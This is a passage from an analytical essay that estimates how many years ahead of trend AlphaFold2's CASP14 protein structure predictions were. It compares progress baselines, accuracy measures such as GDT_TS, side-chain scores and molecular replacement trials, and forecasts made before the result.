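Better contact prediction ended the standstill. Programs had long inferred contacts from positions that change together across related sequences. But if residue A touches B and B touches C, A and C may also change together without touching. Older methods examined one pair at a time, so they could not tell these indirect links from real contacts. From about 2010, new statistical methods considered all pairs at once, which largely solved the problem.

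The new methods took time to affect CASP results because they needed hundreds of related sequences, and most FM targets in 2014 had few. The best group's precision, meaning the share of its most confident predicted contacts that were real, had stayed around 20% for years. It rose to 27% in 2014, 47% in 2016 and 70% in 2018, when several groups used deep neural networks.

Models of whole proteins improved too. According to CASP, the average GDT_TS of the best models of FM targets rose from 52.9 in 2016 to 65.7 in 2018. Easier targets probably do not explain this gain, since the difficulty of FM targets had barely changed. In their slides on the 2018 results, Abriata and Dal Peraro refer to "2 consecutive huge transformations" in the field.

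The best-known chart of this history, in DeepMind's 2020 announcement, shows the median FM score of the best team in each round from 2006 to 2020. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021*, part of a yearly survey of the field from Stanford University, redrew it. The statistics website Our World in Data (2022) then used a program to read values off an image of the redrawn chart, so its numbers are approximate. The three charts are not independent evidence, because the two later ones derive from DeepMind's.

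Other publications give the medians for the three rounds that matter most here. AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020) puts the best score at "around 40" in 2016 and "under 60" in 2018. The 2018 score fits AlphaFold's median of 58.9. The table compares these medians with the hard end of the organisers' trend lines.

| Round | Best team's FM median | Hard end of the trend line |
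|---|---|---|
| CASP12 (2016) | About 40 | About 40 |
| CASP13 (2018) | 58.9 | Just above 60 |
| CASP14 (2020) | 87.0 | About 85 |

The two columns are similar partly by coincidence. One describes how a single team did on a typical FM target, and the other describes the best model from any team on the hardest targets.

### AlQuraishi's estimate for the first AlphaFold

AlQuraishi had already made a similar conversion for the first AlphaFold, describing its advance as "roughly two CASPs in one", or more precisely about 1.8 times the usual gain per round. Since rounds are two years apart, this amounts to about 3.6 years of progress in two years, which put it about 1.6 years ahead of the trend.

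His baseline was the average gain in mean GDT_TS on FM targets from CASP10 to CASP12 (2012 to 2016). He drew one curve for the best group in each round and another for the second best, and projected the average gain to 2018. The second-placed group, from Yang Zhang's laboratory, had improved by almost exactly the expected amount. AlphaFold had improved by nearly twice that amount.

AlQuraishi told readers to take the estimate with "a mountainful of salt", because it depended on only the last few rounds. The difficulty of FM targets can change between rounds, although it seemed to have been stable. He also noted that GDT_TS mostly measures the overall fold, and that his curves were much further from a solution under the stricter GDT_HA.

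The estimate depends heavily on the baseline. In the same post, he writes that the gain from CASP11 to CASP12 was about as large as AlphaFold's. If so, that gain was about 1.8 times his "usual" gain, which is the average of the two rounds between 2012 and 2016, and the gain in the round before it was only about 0.2 times the average. Measured against the CASP11 to CASP12 gain alone, AlphaFold's gain would equal about one round of progress.

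AlQuraishi also suggested why AlphaFold was about one CASP round ahead. Jinbo Xu's group had started predicting distances between residues instead of just contacts, but used a simple program to turn those distances into a structure. Zhang's group still predicted contacts but had a much more sophisticated folding program. The groups were competing and worked largely in secret, so they did not combine their advances. AlphaFold got the benefits of both, and AlQuraishi thought the field might otherwise not have seen their combined effect until CASP14.

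Later results broadly support his estimate, which implies that the first AlphaFold had a 1.6-year lead. Other groups had roughly caught up with it by 2020, two years later, although they had DeepMind's published method to learn from.

AlQuraishi also extended the trend with AlphaFold's result included, and projected that the mean GDT_TS on FM targets would reach about 85 in perhaps four years, or 2022. AlphaFold2 averaged 84.6 on the two hardest classes in 2020, so it made about four years of progress in two against that trend. AlQuraishi had warned, however, that there was no real reason to expect the trend to continue.

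### The jump at the 2016–18 rate

The most recent rate before CASP14 was the one from 2016 to 2018. At the hard end of the trend lines, the best models rose from about 40 to 60, or 10 points a year. They then rose by another 25 points by 2020:

25 / 10 = 2.5 years of progress

AlphaFold2 would then have been only half a year ahead of the trend. Its jump in points was just a quarter larger than the one two years earlier.

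Using the best teams' medians gives a slightly higher estimate. They rose by about 18.9 points from 2016 to 2018, or 9.45 a year, and AlphaFold2 added 28.1 by 2020. That is 3.0 years of progress in two years, a lead of one year. The organisers' averages for the best FM models rose more slowly, by 6.4 points a year. AlphaFold2's average of 84.6 is 18.9 points above their 2018 figure of 65.7, which is also 3.0 years of progress. This last comparison is rough because the 84.6 includes the somewhat easier FM/TBM class but counts only first models.

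The difference between half a year and one year is too small to mean much, because a two-point error in the 2018 score can remove nearly all of the lead or double it. The calculation uses that score as both the end of the baseline and the start of the jump, so an error changes both. Raising the 2018 value on the trend line from 60 to 62 shrinks the jump to 23 points and raises the baseline rate to 11 points a year, which gives 2.1 years. Lowering it to 58 gives a jump of 27 points at 9 points a year, or 3.0 years.

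A more serious problem is that the baseline includes the first AlphaFold, which supplied the 2018 median and probably produced many of the best models behind the 2018 trend line. Using the 2016–18 rate therefore compares DeepMind's second jump with its first. That is a fair way to test whether progress at the frontier was speeding up, but it is little help in estimating how far DeepMind had moved ahead of what the field would have achieved without it.

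### Slower baselines

At the other extreme, one could compare AlphaFold2's gain with the rate of progress during the standstill after 2002. The formula then stops being useful, because dividing by a rate close to zero gives an enormous number. At half a point a year, a gain of 28.1 points equals 56 years of progress. At a tenth of a point a year, it equals 281 years, and at zero the result is undefined. If the measured scores had fallen slightly over the decade, the result would be negative.

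Nobody can measure a rate this slow accurately from CASP results. Suppose each round has 23 FM units, as CASP14 did, and their scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. The average for a round then has a standard error of about 3.1 points, and the difference between two rounds' averages has a standard error of about 4.4 points. If the rounds are ten years apart, two standard errors amount to about 0.9 points a year. A measured rate of zero would therefore be compatible with a true rate of 0.9 points a year, and one could conclude only that the jump was worth at least about 31 years of earlier progress.

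Averaging over CASP's whole history avoids dividing by zero. If predictions without templates started at the random score of about 20 in 1994 and rose to 58.9 in 2018, they improved by 1.62 points a year. At that rate, AlphaFold2's jump equals 17 years of progress. Kryshtafovych and colleagues put the score of random models at 20 to 30, and starting from 30 would make it 23 years. But actual progress was not steady, as it was quick at first, stopped for a decade and then came in large steps.

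A gain in accuracy can convert into a large number of years because the earlier period was unusually slow, even if no single program made an extraordinary advance. This happened with template-based modelling. CASP reports that the accuracy of these models improved more between 2014 and 2016 than in the previous ten years, and that the improvement from 2014 to 2018 was twice that from 2004 to 2014. At the 2004–14 rate, the improvement from 2014 to 2018 would have taken 20 years, so accuracy in 2018 was 16 years ahead of the trend. AlphaFold2 did not yet exist, and half of the four-year period had passed before DeepMind entered CASP.

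### The rate of the other groups

Instead of an earlier period, the baseline can be what everyone else achieved over the same two years. In the averages that Kinch and colleagues give for difficult targets, the top models rose from 62 in CASP13 to 66.5 in CASP14 without AlphaFold2, or 2.25 points a year. AlphaFold2 scored 22.6 points above the 2018 figure:

22.6 / 2.25 = 10 years of progress

The lead over the trend is then eight years. The other groups were 18.1 points behind in 2020 and, at that pace, would have caught up in 2028. Nobody can check this, because the other groups soon adopted AlphaFold2.

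However, the comparison is probably uneven. Kinch and colleagues leave AlphaFold2 out of the 66.5, but they do not exclude any group from the 62, which they take from the published CASP13 assessment. Since DeepMind came first in that round, an average of the top models almost certainly includes some of its models. If so, the baseline includes DeepMind in 2018 but not in 2020, and the other groups improved by more than 4.5 points.

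Suppose AlphaFold beat the next best model by an average of nine points on the third of its targets where it had the best model. Removing it would then lower the 2018 average by three points, to 59. The other groups would have gained 7.5 points by 2020, or 3.75 a year, and AlphaFold2's jump would equal six years of progress instead of ten.

Other small changes to the 2018 average raise the answer. Adjusting for the mix of difficulty classes, as calculated earlier, might raise the average to 63.6. The organisers' FM average is higher still, at 65.7, even though it covers only the hardest class. It counts the best model that any group submitted, which is probably part of the reason it differs from the 62. It is therefore not a fair match for the 66.5, which counts only first models, but the table shows the result of using it anyway.

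| 2018 starting point | Others' gain per year | AlphaFold2's gain | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59, other groups only (illustration) | 3.75 | 22.6 | 6 |
| 62, as published | 2.25 | 22.6 | 10 |
| 63.6, adjusted for the mix of classes | 1.45 | 21.0 | 14 |
| 65.7, the organisers' FM average | 0.40 | 18.9 | 47 |

The first row uses 59 only to calculate the other groups' rate and still measures AlphaFold2's gain from 62. The starting values differ by less than seven points, but the results range from 6 to 47 years. The other groups gained so little that a difference of a few points can multiply or halve their rate. The ten-year figure therefore has a very wide margin of error.

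Comparing the second-best group in each round avoids the main inconsistency, because it leaves DeepMind out in both years. John Jumper put DeepMind's lead at about six points in 2018 and 25 in 2020. If those figures refer to FM medians, the second-best score rose from about 53 to 62, or 4.5 points a year. At that rate, AlphaFold2's gain of 28.1 points over the first AlphaFold would have taken 6.2 years instead of two, which would put it 4.2 years ahead of the trend.

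Two further effects make the other groups' rate of improvement uncertain. Without DeepMind's 2018 method to learn from, they would probably have improved more slowly, and AlphaFold2's jump would be worth more years. But if the 2020 targets were harder, the groups improved by more than their scores show. If harder targets lowered scores by three points, the runner-up's true gain would be 12 points instead of 9, and AlphaFold2's would be 31.1 instead of 28.1. The jump would then be worth 5.2 years instead of 6.2.

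### Which baseline to use

AlQuraishi estimated that AlphaFold's gain in 2018 was 1.8 times the average gain per round from 2012 to 2016, before DeepMind entered the contest. The best team's median rose by 18.9 points in 2018, so the earlier average would be about 10.5 points per round, or 5.25 a year. At that rate, AlphaFold2's 28.1-point gain would equal 5.4 years of progress. This conversion is rough because it mixes AlQuraishi's means with DeepMind's medians.

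| Baseline | Points per year | AlphaFold2's gain | Years of progress | Lead over trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard end of the trend lines, 2016–18 | 10 | 25 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Best team's FM median, 2016–18 | 9.45 | 28.1 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Average of the best FM models, 2016–18 | 6.4 | 18.9 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Best groups, 2012–16, from AlQuraishi's estimate | 5.25 | 28.1 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Second-best group's FM median, 2018–20 | 4.5 | 28.1 | 6.2 | 4.2 |
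| Best of all other groups, 2018–20 | 2.25 | 22.6 | 10 | 8 |
| FM scores since the first round, 1994–2018 | 1.62 | 28.1 | 17 | 15 |
| Standstill, 2002–12 | About 0 | 28.1 | No upper limit | No upper limit |

The 2016–18 rate was probably too fast to last, which makes three years a low estimate of the jump, although somebody forecasting in 2018 could reasonably have extended it because it was the latest rate available. It included DeepMind's own first jump, and it depended on a source of improvement that was running out. CASP found no noticeable increase in the accuracy of predicted contacts between 2018 and 2020, after rises of 20 points or more in each of the two previous rounds. The other groups' models of hard targets also improved much less than the best models had in the previous round.

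The standstill of the 2000s is an equally unrepresentative baseline, but one that is too slow. By 2018 the field had working methods that many groups were still improving, so nobody had good reason to expect progress to slow to that pace again.

The rates of about five points a year seem the most defensible, because they exclude DeepMind and come from periods when the newer methods were in use. The estimates for the best groups from 2012 to 2016 and for the runner-up from 2018 to 2020 also agree fairly well, although they rely on different people's figures. At that rate, AlphaFold2 made five or six years of progress in two years, which put it three or four years ahead of the trend.

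These numbers are still rough. If the best team's median in 2016 was 38 instead of 40, the estimate based on AlQuraishi's work falls from 5.4 years to 4.8, and if it was 42, the estimate rises to 6.0. The calculation also assumes that every point of GDT_TS is equally hard to gain, which is doubtful for a score that cannot exceed 100.

### Starting from 2016 or 2018

All of these calculations measure the jump from 2018. Starting from 2016 instead combines both versions of AlphaFold into one jump, from a median of about 40 to 87.0, a gain of 47 points in four years. At 5.25 points a year, that gain would have taken nine years, five more than it did. Of that five-year lead, the first AlphaFold contributed 1.6 years and AlphaFold2 3.4.

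Measuring the jump from 2016 instead of 2018 only makes sense with a baseline that ends by 2016. The first AlphaFold cannot be ahead of the 2016–18 trend, because its own result sets the trend's 2018 endpoint. At that trend's rate of 9.45 points a year, the 47-point gain from 2016 to 2020 equals five years of progress. The gain took four years, so the lead over the trend is one year, the same as with a 2018 start.

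A 2016 baseline is better for measuring DeepMind's total effect on the field, because its first entry had already raised the 2018 scores. For AlphaFold2 alone, the baseline should be 2018, because starting from 2016 would credit it with about 19 points that its predecessor had already gained.

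## How the choice of accuracy measure changes the size of the jump

All the estimates in years are based on GDT_TS. Scoring the same CASP14 models in other ways can make AlphaFold2's lead look several times larger or almost disappear. The lead tends to be largest on measures that depend on fine detail and smallest on those that only require the right fold.

### Backbone errors in ångströms

DeepMind calculated RMSD over the best-fitting 95% of each domain's residues, so that a loose tail could not dominate the result. By this measure, AlphaFold2's median backbone error was 0.96 Å, and the next best group's was 2.8 Å, 2.9 times as large. For comparison, a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.

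The ratio of the runner-up's error to AlphaFold2's is uncertain because CASP14 had fewer than 100 domains. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.85 to 1.16 Å for AlphaFold2 and from 2.7 to 4.0 Å for the runner-up. Dividing opposite ends of the two intervals gives ratios from 2.3 to 4.7.

Leaving out the worst 5% of residues also lowers the absolute figures. AlphaFold2's median error was 0.96 Å without those residues and two-thirds higher, 1.6 Å, over all alpha carbons.

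When DeepMind measured error over every atom instead of only the backbone, AlphaFold2's median error rose to 1.5 Å and the next-best method's rose to 3.5 Å, and the ratio between them fell to 2.3. Both errors rose because side chains are harder to place than the backbone.

### GDT_HA and lDDT

GDT_HA has stricter cutoffs than GDT_TS, but that does not guarantee a larger lead. The difference between the leads depends only on the cutoffs that the two scores do not share:

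lead in GDT_HA − lead in GDT_TS = (lead at 0.5 Å − lead at 8 Å) / 4

The lead at 0.5 Å is the percentage of residues that one model places within 0.5 Å minus the percentage that the other does. The lead at 8 Å is calculated the same way. The invented models below show both possibilities.

| Model | 0.5 Å | 1 Å | 2 Å | 4 Å | 8 Å | GDT_TS | GDT_HA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 40% | 74% | 92% | 98% | 100% | 91 | 76 |
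| Rival with the right fold | 10% | 30% | 60% | 88% | 98% | 69 | 47 |
| Rival with the wrong fold | 2% | 5% | 12% | 25% | 50% | 23 | 11 |

AlphaFold2's lead over the rival with the right fold grows from 22 points in GDT_TS to 29 in GDT_HA. Both models place nearly every residue within 8 Å, so the 8 Å cutoff, which GDT_HA omits, barely separates them. AlphaFold2's lead over the rival with the wrong fold shrinks from 68 points to 65, because the gap between those two models was largest at 8 Å.

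In CASP14 the first situation was far more common, since other groups found the right fold for most of the hard units. Kinch and colleagues tested the effect by ranking the groups on those units with the formula used to assess template-based models in the previous round. This formula combines GDT_HA, lDDT, two other local scores and a grade for each group's own error estimates. The top groups' totals were further apart than under the official formula, and AlphaFold2 stood out more. Ranking by lDDT alone left the same seven groups at the top.

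The official high-accuracy assessment used strict scores, but its gap between AlphaFold2 and BAKER was only about 1.2 standard deviations, compared with 1.67 for GDT_TS. However, the smaller figure is a difference between medians over all classes, while the GDT_TS figure is a difference between averages. The assessment's formula also included the groups' error estimates and a check on backbone geometry, so it did not measure positional accuracy alone.

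The same lead would look smaller in lDDT than in GDT_HA because lDDT scores in practice run only from about 0.2 to somewhat below 1, which leaves less room for them to differ.

### Side chains

Kinch and colleagues also compared side chains on the seven hard units with good X-ray data. They used GDC_SC, a score from 0 to 100 that works like GDT but measures how accurately the side chains are placed. For each unit, the rival in the table is the group with the next best side chains.

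| Unit | AlphaFold2, GDT_TS | Rival, GDT_TS | AlphaFold2, side chains | Rival, side chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1065s2 | 98.5 | 96.2 | 71.5 | 60.0 |
| T1046s1 | 97.2 | 80.9 | 60.6 | 30.3 |
| T1082 | 95.3 | 70.0 | 64.0 | 26.2 |
| T1049 | 93.1 | 71.3 | 65.1 | 34.5 |
| T1074 | 89.8 | 60.6 | 57.0 | 16.7 |
| T1090 | 89.0 | 68.1 | 60.2 | 29.5 |
| T1064 | 87.0 | 33.2 | 59.9 | 11.3 |
| Average | 92.8 | 68.6 | 62.6 | 29.8 |

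AlphaFold2's average score is 1.35 times its rivals' in GDT_TS and 2.1 times theirs for side chains. The ratio is 1.7 (0.68 to 0.40) on a third score, which compares the areas where side chains touch each other and needs no superposition.

T1065s2 shows most clearly what a strict score adds. BAKER's model was only 2.3 points behind AlphaFold2's on the backbone but 11.5 points behind on side chains. Both models were close to the maximum GDT_TS, so that measure could barely separate them.

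Kinch and colleagues caution that AlphaFold2's lead on side chains may be explained by its better backbones rather than a particular strength at side chains. A side chain can hardly be in the right place if its backbone is not. The table gives some support for this explanation. BAKER's model of T1065s2 had a GDT_TS of 96.2 and a side-chain score of 60.0, while AlphaFold2's model of T1046s1 had a GDT_TS of 97.2 and a side-chain score of 60.6. The two groups' side chains scored about the same when their backbones were about equally good, though this is only one pair of models, and they are of different proteins.

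The comparison also reverses if one measures each model's distance from a perfect score. In GDT_TS, the rivals fell 31.4 points short of 100 and AlphaFold2 7.2, so AlphaFold2 had less than a quarter of their error. For side chains, the rivals fell 70.2 points short and AlphaFold2 37.4, so it still had more than half of their error. The RMSD medians follow the same pattern, with a larger ratio for the backbone than for all atoms. AlphaFold2 therefore had much more room left to improve on side chains than on the backbone, although no method could score 100 on side chains that move about on a protein's surface.

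### Why the z-scores are highest for side chains

Of the single scores that Kinch and colleagues tried on the 38 hard units, GDC_SC gave AlphaFold2 its highest total z-score, 186.4, or 4.9 standard deviations per unit, against 2.65 for GDT_TS over all 92 units. Some of the difference comes from the harder set of units, but within that set AlphaFold2's total was still 12.4% higher for side chains than for the matching score over all atoms, and 14.5% higher when the contact score counted only side chains.

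A z-score divides AlphaFold2's lead over the other groups' average by the standard deviation of their scores, which is smaller for side chains. Suppose the other groups average 45 in GDT_TS on some target, with a standard deviation of 15, and AlphaFold2 scores 90. Its z-score is (90 − 45) / 15 = 3. Now suppose the others average 15 for side chains, with a standard deviation of 8, and AlphaFold2 scores 60. It leads by 45 points again, but its z-score is 45 / 8 = 5.6.

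Side-chain scores are less spread out because models with a wrong or rough backbone all have nearly every side chain wrong. GDT_TS can separate a poor model from a mediocre one, but a side-chain score puts both near the bottom. AlphaFold2's high z-scores therefore partly reflect how little the side-chain measure distinguishes between the other groups.

### How close to 100 a model can get

Experimental errors prevent models from reaching a perfect GDT_TS. Kryshtafovych and colleagues call a model competitive with experiment if it scores above 90, but that threshold came from the trend lines of earlier rounds, so it also reflects the errors of the prediction programs. Comparing experimental structures of the same protein in different crystals measures this limit more directly. Millán, Keegan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the utility of CASP14 models for molecular replacement*, estimate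 that such a comparison gives an effective RMSD of about 0.4 Å at best.

If every part of a protein were uncertain by that much, GDT_TS would still be close to 100, because nearly all residues would be within 1 Å. Losing ten points takes much larger differences, such as 40% of the residues being between 1 and 2 Å off, or 10% being more than 8 Å off. An accurate model therefore loses points mostly in a few regions that are clearly in a different place, such as a loop that a neighbouring molecule pushes aside in the crystal.

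The limit on a model's score varies from one target to the next. It must be at least 98.5 for T1065s2, since AlphaFold2 reached that score, but it may be only about 87 for the coronavirus protein T1064, where contacts in the crystal affected the structure. The flagellar subunit T1047s1 has a loop that swaps places with the same loop in its neighbour. AlphaFold2's first model scored 50.5 against the real structure and 59.7 against a version with the loop swapped back.

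Poor geometry in the experimental structure could also lower the score of a good model. In their conference slides, Lupas and colleagues checked whether the distances between backbone atoms were more natural in the models or in the targets. The models consistently had the better geometry for only a few targets, so poor experimental geometry explains few of the points that models lost.

A pass mark of 90 is a rough convention, and whether AlphaFold2 passes depends on which targets are counted. Its median score is above 90 for all units together but 87.0 for the FM units. Only 14 of its first models for the 38 hard units scored above 90, although 29 scored above 80.

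### Years of progress on a logarithmic scale

The limit of 100 points also affects the conversion into years. The calculation that gave ten years assumed that other groups would keep gaining 2.25 points a year. Starting from 66.5 in 2020, they would pass 100 in 2035, which is impossible.

An alternative is to assume that a field removes the same share of its remaining error each year, so that going from 80 to 90 is as hard as going from 60 to 80. The logarithm of the remaining error then falls at a steady rate, and the conversion becomes:

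years of progress = 2 × ln(E₀ / E_A) / ln(E₀ / E_G)

E₀ is the remaining error of the best models in 2018, and E_A and E_G are the remaining errors of AlphaFold2 and the other groups in 2020. The factor of 2 is there because the other groups took two years to get from E₀ to E_G.

With a limit of 100, the best models' average of 62 in 2018 leaves an error of 38. The other groups cut this to 33.5 and AlphaFold2 cut it to 15.4:

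2 × ln(38 / 15.4) / ln(38 / 33.5) = 2 × 0.903 / 0.126 = 14.3 years

With a limit of 90, the three errors are 28, 5.4 and 23.5:

2 × ln(28 / 5.4) / ln(28 / 23.5) = 2 × 1.646 / 0.175 = 18.8 years

The ten-year estimate becomes 14 or 19 years, although the scores have not changed. The same adjustment raises the estimates from other baselines by a larger proportion. For the baselines that end in 2018, the formula uses the fall in error from 2016 to 2018 as the earlier rate.

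| Baseline | Linear | Limit of 100 | Limit of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard end of the trend lines, 2016–18 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 7.0 |
| Best team's FM median, 2016–18 | 3.0 | 6.1 | 9.9 |
| Second-best group's FM median, 2018–20 | 6.2 | 10.8 | 16.8 |
| Best of all other groups, 2018–20 | 10 | 14.3 | 18.8 |

The first two rows matter most for whether progress sped up. AlphaFold2 was at most a year ahead of the 2016–18 trend on the linear scale, but three to four years ahead on the logarithmic scale with a limit of 100. The gap between the best team's median score and 100 shrank by about a third between 2016 and 2018, and AlphaFold2 then closed about two-thirds of what was left.

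The values in the right-hand column are probably too high. AlphaFold2 exceeded 90 on 14 hard units, so 90 is not a true limit. The results also become unstable when a score is close to the limit. Raising AlphaFold2's FM median from 87 to 88 would increase the 9.9 years in the second row to 11.6. A limit of 95 is easier to defend and gives about 16 years in the last row.

GDT_TS is already roughly logarithmic in ångströms, which is also an argument for keeping the linear scale. Taking the logarithm of the remaining GDT_TS error applies a second correction. This seems reasonable near the top of the scale, where GDT_TS stops registering improvements, but less so for the rise from 40 to 60. AlphaFold2's gain covered both the middle and the top, so the linear figures are probably somewhat low and the logarithmic ones somewhat high.

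### Counting the targets that pass

Another way to measure progress is to count the targets that reach a pass mark. The choice of pass mark can determine the result. For the seven units in the side-chain table, the counts below use the highest first-model GDT_TS that Kinch and colleagues report for any group other than AlphaFold2.

| GDT_TS above | AlphaFold2 | Best of the others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
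| 40 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 50 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 70 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 85 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| 95 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

With a pass mark of 40, AlphaFold2 has no lead. With a pass mark of 85, it passes on every unit while the others pass on one. At 95 the lead shrinks because AlphaFold2 starts to fail too. A pass mark exaggerates a lead most when the mark falls between the two groups' typical scores.

The other groups together missed the usual pass mark for a correct fold, about 50, on only about seven of the 38 hard units, so AlphaFold2 could have added at most about seven correct folds. Even this number depends on small differences in score, as AlphaFold2's model of T1047s1 passed by only half a point. Kinch and colleagues use 50 in some places and 45 in others, and they found that models between the two marks tended to have a distorted but recognisable fold. For example, two servers scored 46.6 and 47.7 on T1074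 with models that had the right eight-stranded sheet, but the sheet was not closed into a barrel.

Counting correct folds may show no jump from CASP13, in 2018, to CASP14. Kinch and colleagues note that for every hard unit in CASP13, at least one model roughly captured the fold. This standard is looser than requiring a first model to score above 50, and it counts models from every group, including DeepMind. Still, anyone who defined the problem as finding the right fold could have considered it largely solved before AlphaFold2.

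AlphaFold2 can fail a stricter test even when its GDT_TS is excellent. Its model of both domains of T1053, a 576-residue bacterial protein, had a GDT_TS of 89.4. The kinase-like domain binds the small molecule ADP. Assessors used the program FTMap to predict from the model where small molecules would bind, but the predictions did not match the ADP site.

### Solving crystal structures

A more practical test is whether a model can help solve a crystal structure. An X-ray detector records the strength of each scattered beam but not its phase (the position of the wave's peaks), and a crystallographer needs both to locate the atoms. In molecular replacement, the crystallographer finds how a similar structure would fit in the crystal and uses it to estimate the phases. A predicted structure can be used instead if it is accurate enough.

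Millán and colleagues devised a score, the relative expected log-likelihood gain (reLLG), that measures how well a model's electron density overlaps with the target's. A value of 1 corresponds to the 0.4 Å difference between two good crystal structures. AlphaFold2's average z-score on reLLG was 8.28, about three times its average on GDT_TS.

High scores are hard to reach because the score depends on the fourth power of the correlation between the two densities, summed over all detail down to 2 Å. By the formula, once errors exceed about 1 Å, doubling them divides the score by about eight. A complete model with an error of 1 Å throughout would score about 0.14, and one with an error of 2 Å about 0.02. Most of the other groups' models would therefore have had similar scores, close to zero. Groups also score higher if they correctly estimate which parts of their models are unreliable. The best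 model of any target scored 0.65, so even AlphaFold2 still fell short of experiment by this measure.

AlphaFold2's lead is much smaller when the same score is used as a pass mark. Crystallographers commonly expect molecular replacement to work with a related protein that shares at least 30% of the target's sequence, which corresponds to a reLLG of just under 0.1. Most of AlphaFold2's models reached that level, but so did a substantial fraction of the best models from other groups.

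Rules of thumb based on RMSD differ in the same way. *AlphaFold two years on*, a review of later tests, puts the usual requirement at an RMSD below 1.5 Å. The median was 0.96 Å for AlphaFold2 and 2.8 Å for the runner-up, so the typical AlphaFold2 model would meet this requirement and the runner-up's would not. *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* gives a looser rule, an error of 1 to 2 Å over about half of the structure, which many more of the other groups' models might meet.

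Actual trials are more reliable than either rule. In *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement*, McCoy, Sammito and Read (2022) tried AlphaFold2's models on 34 crystal structures connected with CASP14. They solved 31 and partly solved two more. The models failed only on a single long helix, which CASP had cancelled as a target and which could be solved with a generic piece of helix. These results show that the models were useful, but measuring AlphaFold2's lead would require the same trials with other groups' models.

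Assessors ran such trials for a few targets, including T1100, the membrane protein from Lupas's laboratory. Lupas and colleagues considered the other groups' models poor starting points, but McCoy and colleagues report that several submitted models, not only AlphaFold2's, gave a solution. The two accounts are compatible if the other models worked less well or needed trimming first. Either way, other groups' models could also solve the structure, despite AlphaFold2's lead of about 25 points in GDT_TS.

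Two other targets had been just as hard to solve. For T1089, the slides by Lupas and colleagues appear to show that the 20 best models from other groups would all have worked. T1058, an iron-processing protein from a bacterial membrane, was harder for other groups' models. The laboratory that had been stuck on it for a year reports in *Computational models in the service of X-ray and cryo-EM structure determination* (Kryshtafovych, Moult and colleagues, 2021) that it tried more than 30 server models, many with the correct fold, and none worked. AlphaFold2's model, which turned out to be within 0.97 Å of the final structure over its alpha carbons, gave a clear solution. The slides suggest that a model from one expert group, FEIG-R3, would also have worked.

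The accuracy a model needs to solve a crystal structure varies widely, partly because the quality of the X-ray data varies. McCoy and colleagues expect a typical crystal with data at about 3 Å resolution to require a complete model with an error below 1 Å. The final data for T1058 had a resolution of 3.1 Å, so only a very accurate model was likely to succeed. A short piece of helix can be enough when the resolution is better than about 2.2 Å, and a single atom can be enough at about 1 Å. Half of the crystal structures in the public database have a resolution of 2.2 Å or better. For many of those, AlphaFold2's extra accuracy would have saved work, but people could have solved the structure without it.

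## Earlier forecasts and the dispute over discontinuity

Another way to judge the jump is to compare it with what people expected. Few specialists published forecasts before CASP14, and most statements about how early AlphaFold2 came were made after the results. They range from two years to several decades early.

### What AlQuraishi expected

Mohammed AlQuraishi made the clearest published forecast in 2018. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, he predicted a mean GDT_TS of about 85 on free-modelling (FM) targets by 2022, which AlphaFold2 reached two years early. At that level, he wrote, one could call the problem solved "in terms of gross topology". He had little confidence in the forecast, and he thought people had left the conference "a bit too optimistic" because DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event and its engineering might not bring a second gain like the first.

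After CASP14, in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi described a further, previously unpublished expectation from 2018, that most targets would not score above 90 until the late 2020s. He had also expected a median backbone error of 4 Å by 2022, and 1.6 Å no sooner than the end of the decade. Some people on Twitter were quoting his 2018 post as a correct prediction, but he insisted that it was not.

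Going by this recollection, AlphaFold2 was about eight years early. The two figures do not conflict, because the published forecast was about getting the fold right and the recollection is about getting the details right. The recollection is weaker evidence, though, because AlQuraishi wrote it down after seeing the results, which may have changed what he remembered expecting. A guess he had made only a few days before learning the score is probably more reliable. He had heard that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, and he assumed this meant a median of about 80. The median over all targets was 92.4, so even with that hint he guessed about 12 points too low.

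The eight-year figure also depends on which targets AlQuraishi had in mind. AlphaFold2 scored above 90 on most of the units it entered (63%). On the FM units, even the best model from any group scored above 90 only about 30% of the time. If he meant hard targets, as in his published forecast, what he expected in the late 2020s had not yet happened in 2020.

### "Decades" early, and the Metaculus question

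The claim that AlphaFold2 came decades early comes from Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel laureate who was then President of the Royal Society. In DeepMind's announcement, he said the advance occurred "decades before many people in the field would have predicted".

Ramakrishnan, speaking in the company's own announcement, did not name anybody who had made such a prediction or say what level of accuracy he meant. He may still have been right about many biologists. Anyone extending CASP's average rate of progress since 1994 would have expected AlphaFold2's score about 17 years after 2018, and those who mainly remembered the standstill of the 2000s might not have expected it at all. Specialists who had followed the rounds since 2012 had reason to expect it sooner.

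Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where users estimate the probability of future events, were more optimistic. From early 2019 onwards, they estimated a more than 80% chance of a breakthrough in accurately predicting protein structure before 2031.

That figure says little about timing, but a simple model gives a rough idea. Six CASP rounds were due between 2020 and 2030. If a breakthrough was equally likely in each round and had an 80% chance of happening in at least one of them, the chance per round, p, follows from:

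(1 − p)⁶ = 0.2, so p = 0.235

A forecaster who reasoned this way would have given a breakthrough at CASP14 a chance of about 24%, and the cumulative chance would have passed 50% only in the 2024 round. A breakthrough in 2020 would have been early but not astonishing. Most people would probably have given CASP14 a lower chance than later rounds, which would make a breakthrough there more surprising.

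AlphaFold2 did not strictly meet the question's definition of a breakthrough. The question was still open in October 2025, when the page for a different Metaculus question, *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021), listed the breakthrough question at 99%. The 80% therefore does not measure how likely forecasters thought AlphaFold2's result was. If the definition required higher accuracy than AlphaFold2 reached, they must have considered a result like AlphaFold2's at least that likely.

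### The ten-year test

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what one would have expected by extrapolation, measured by how many years early it came. This is the same calculation as the lead over trend. Unlike surprise, which depends on who was forecasting, a discontinuity in this sense depends on the trend.

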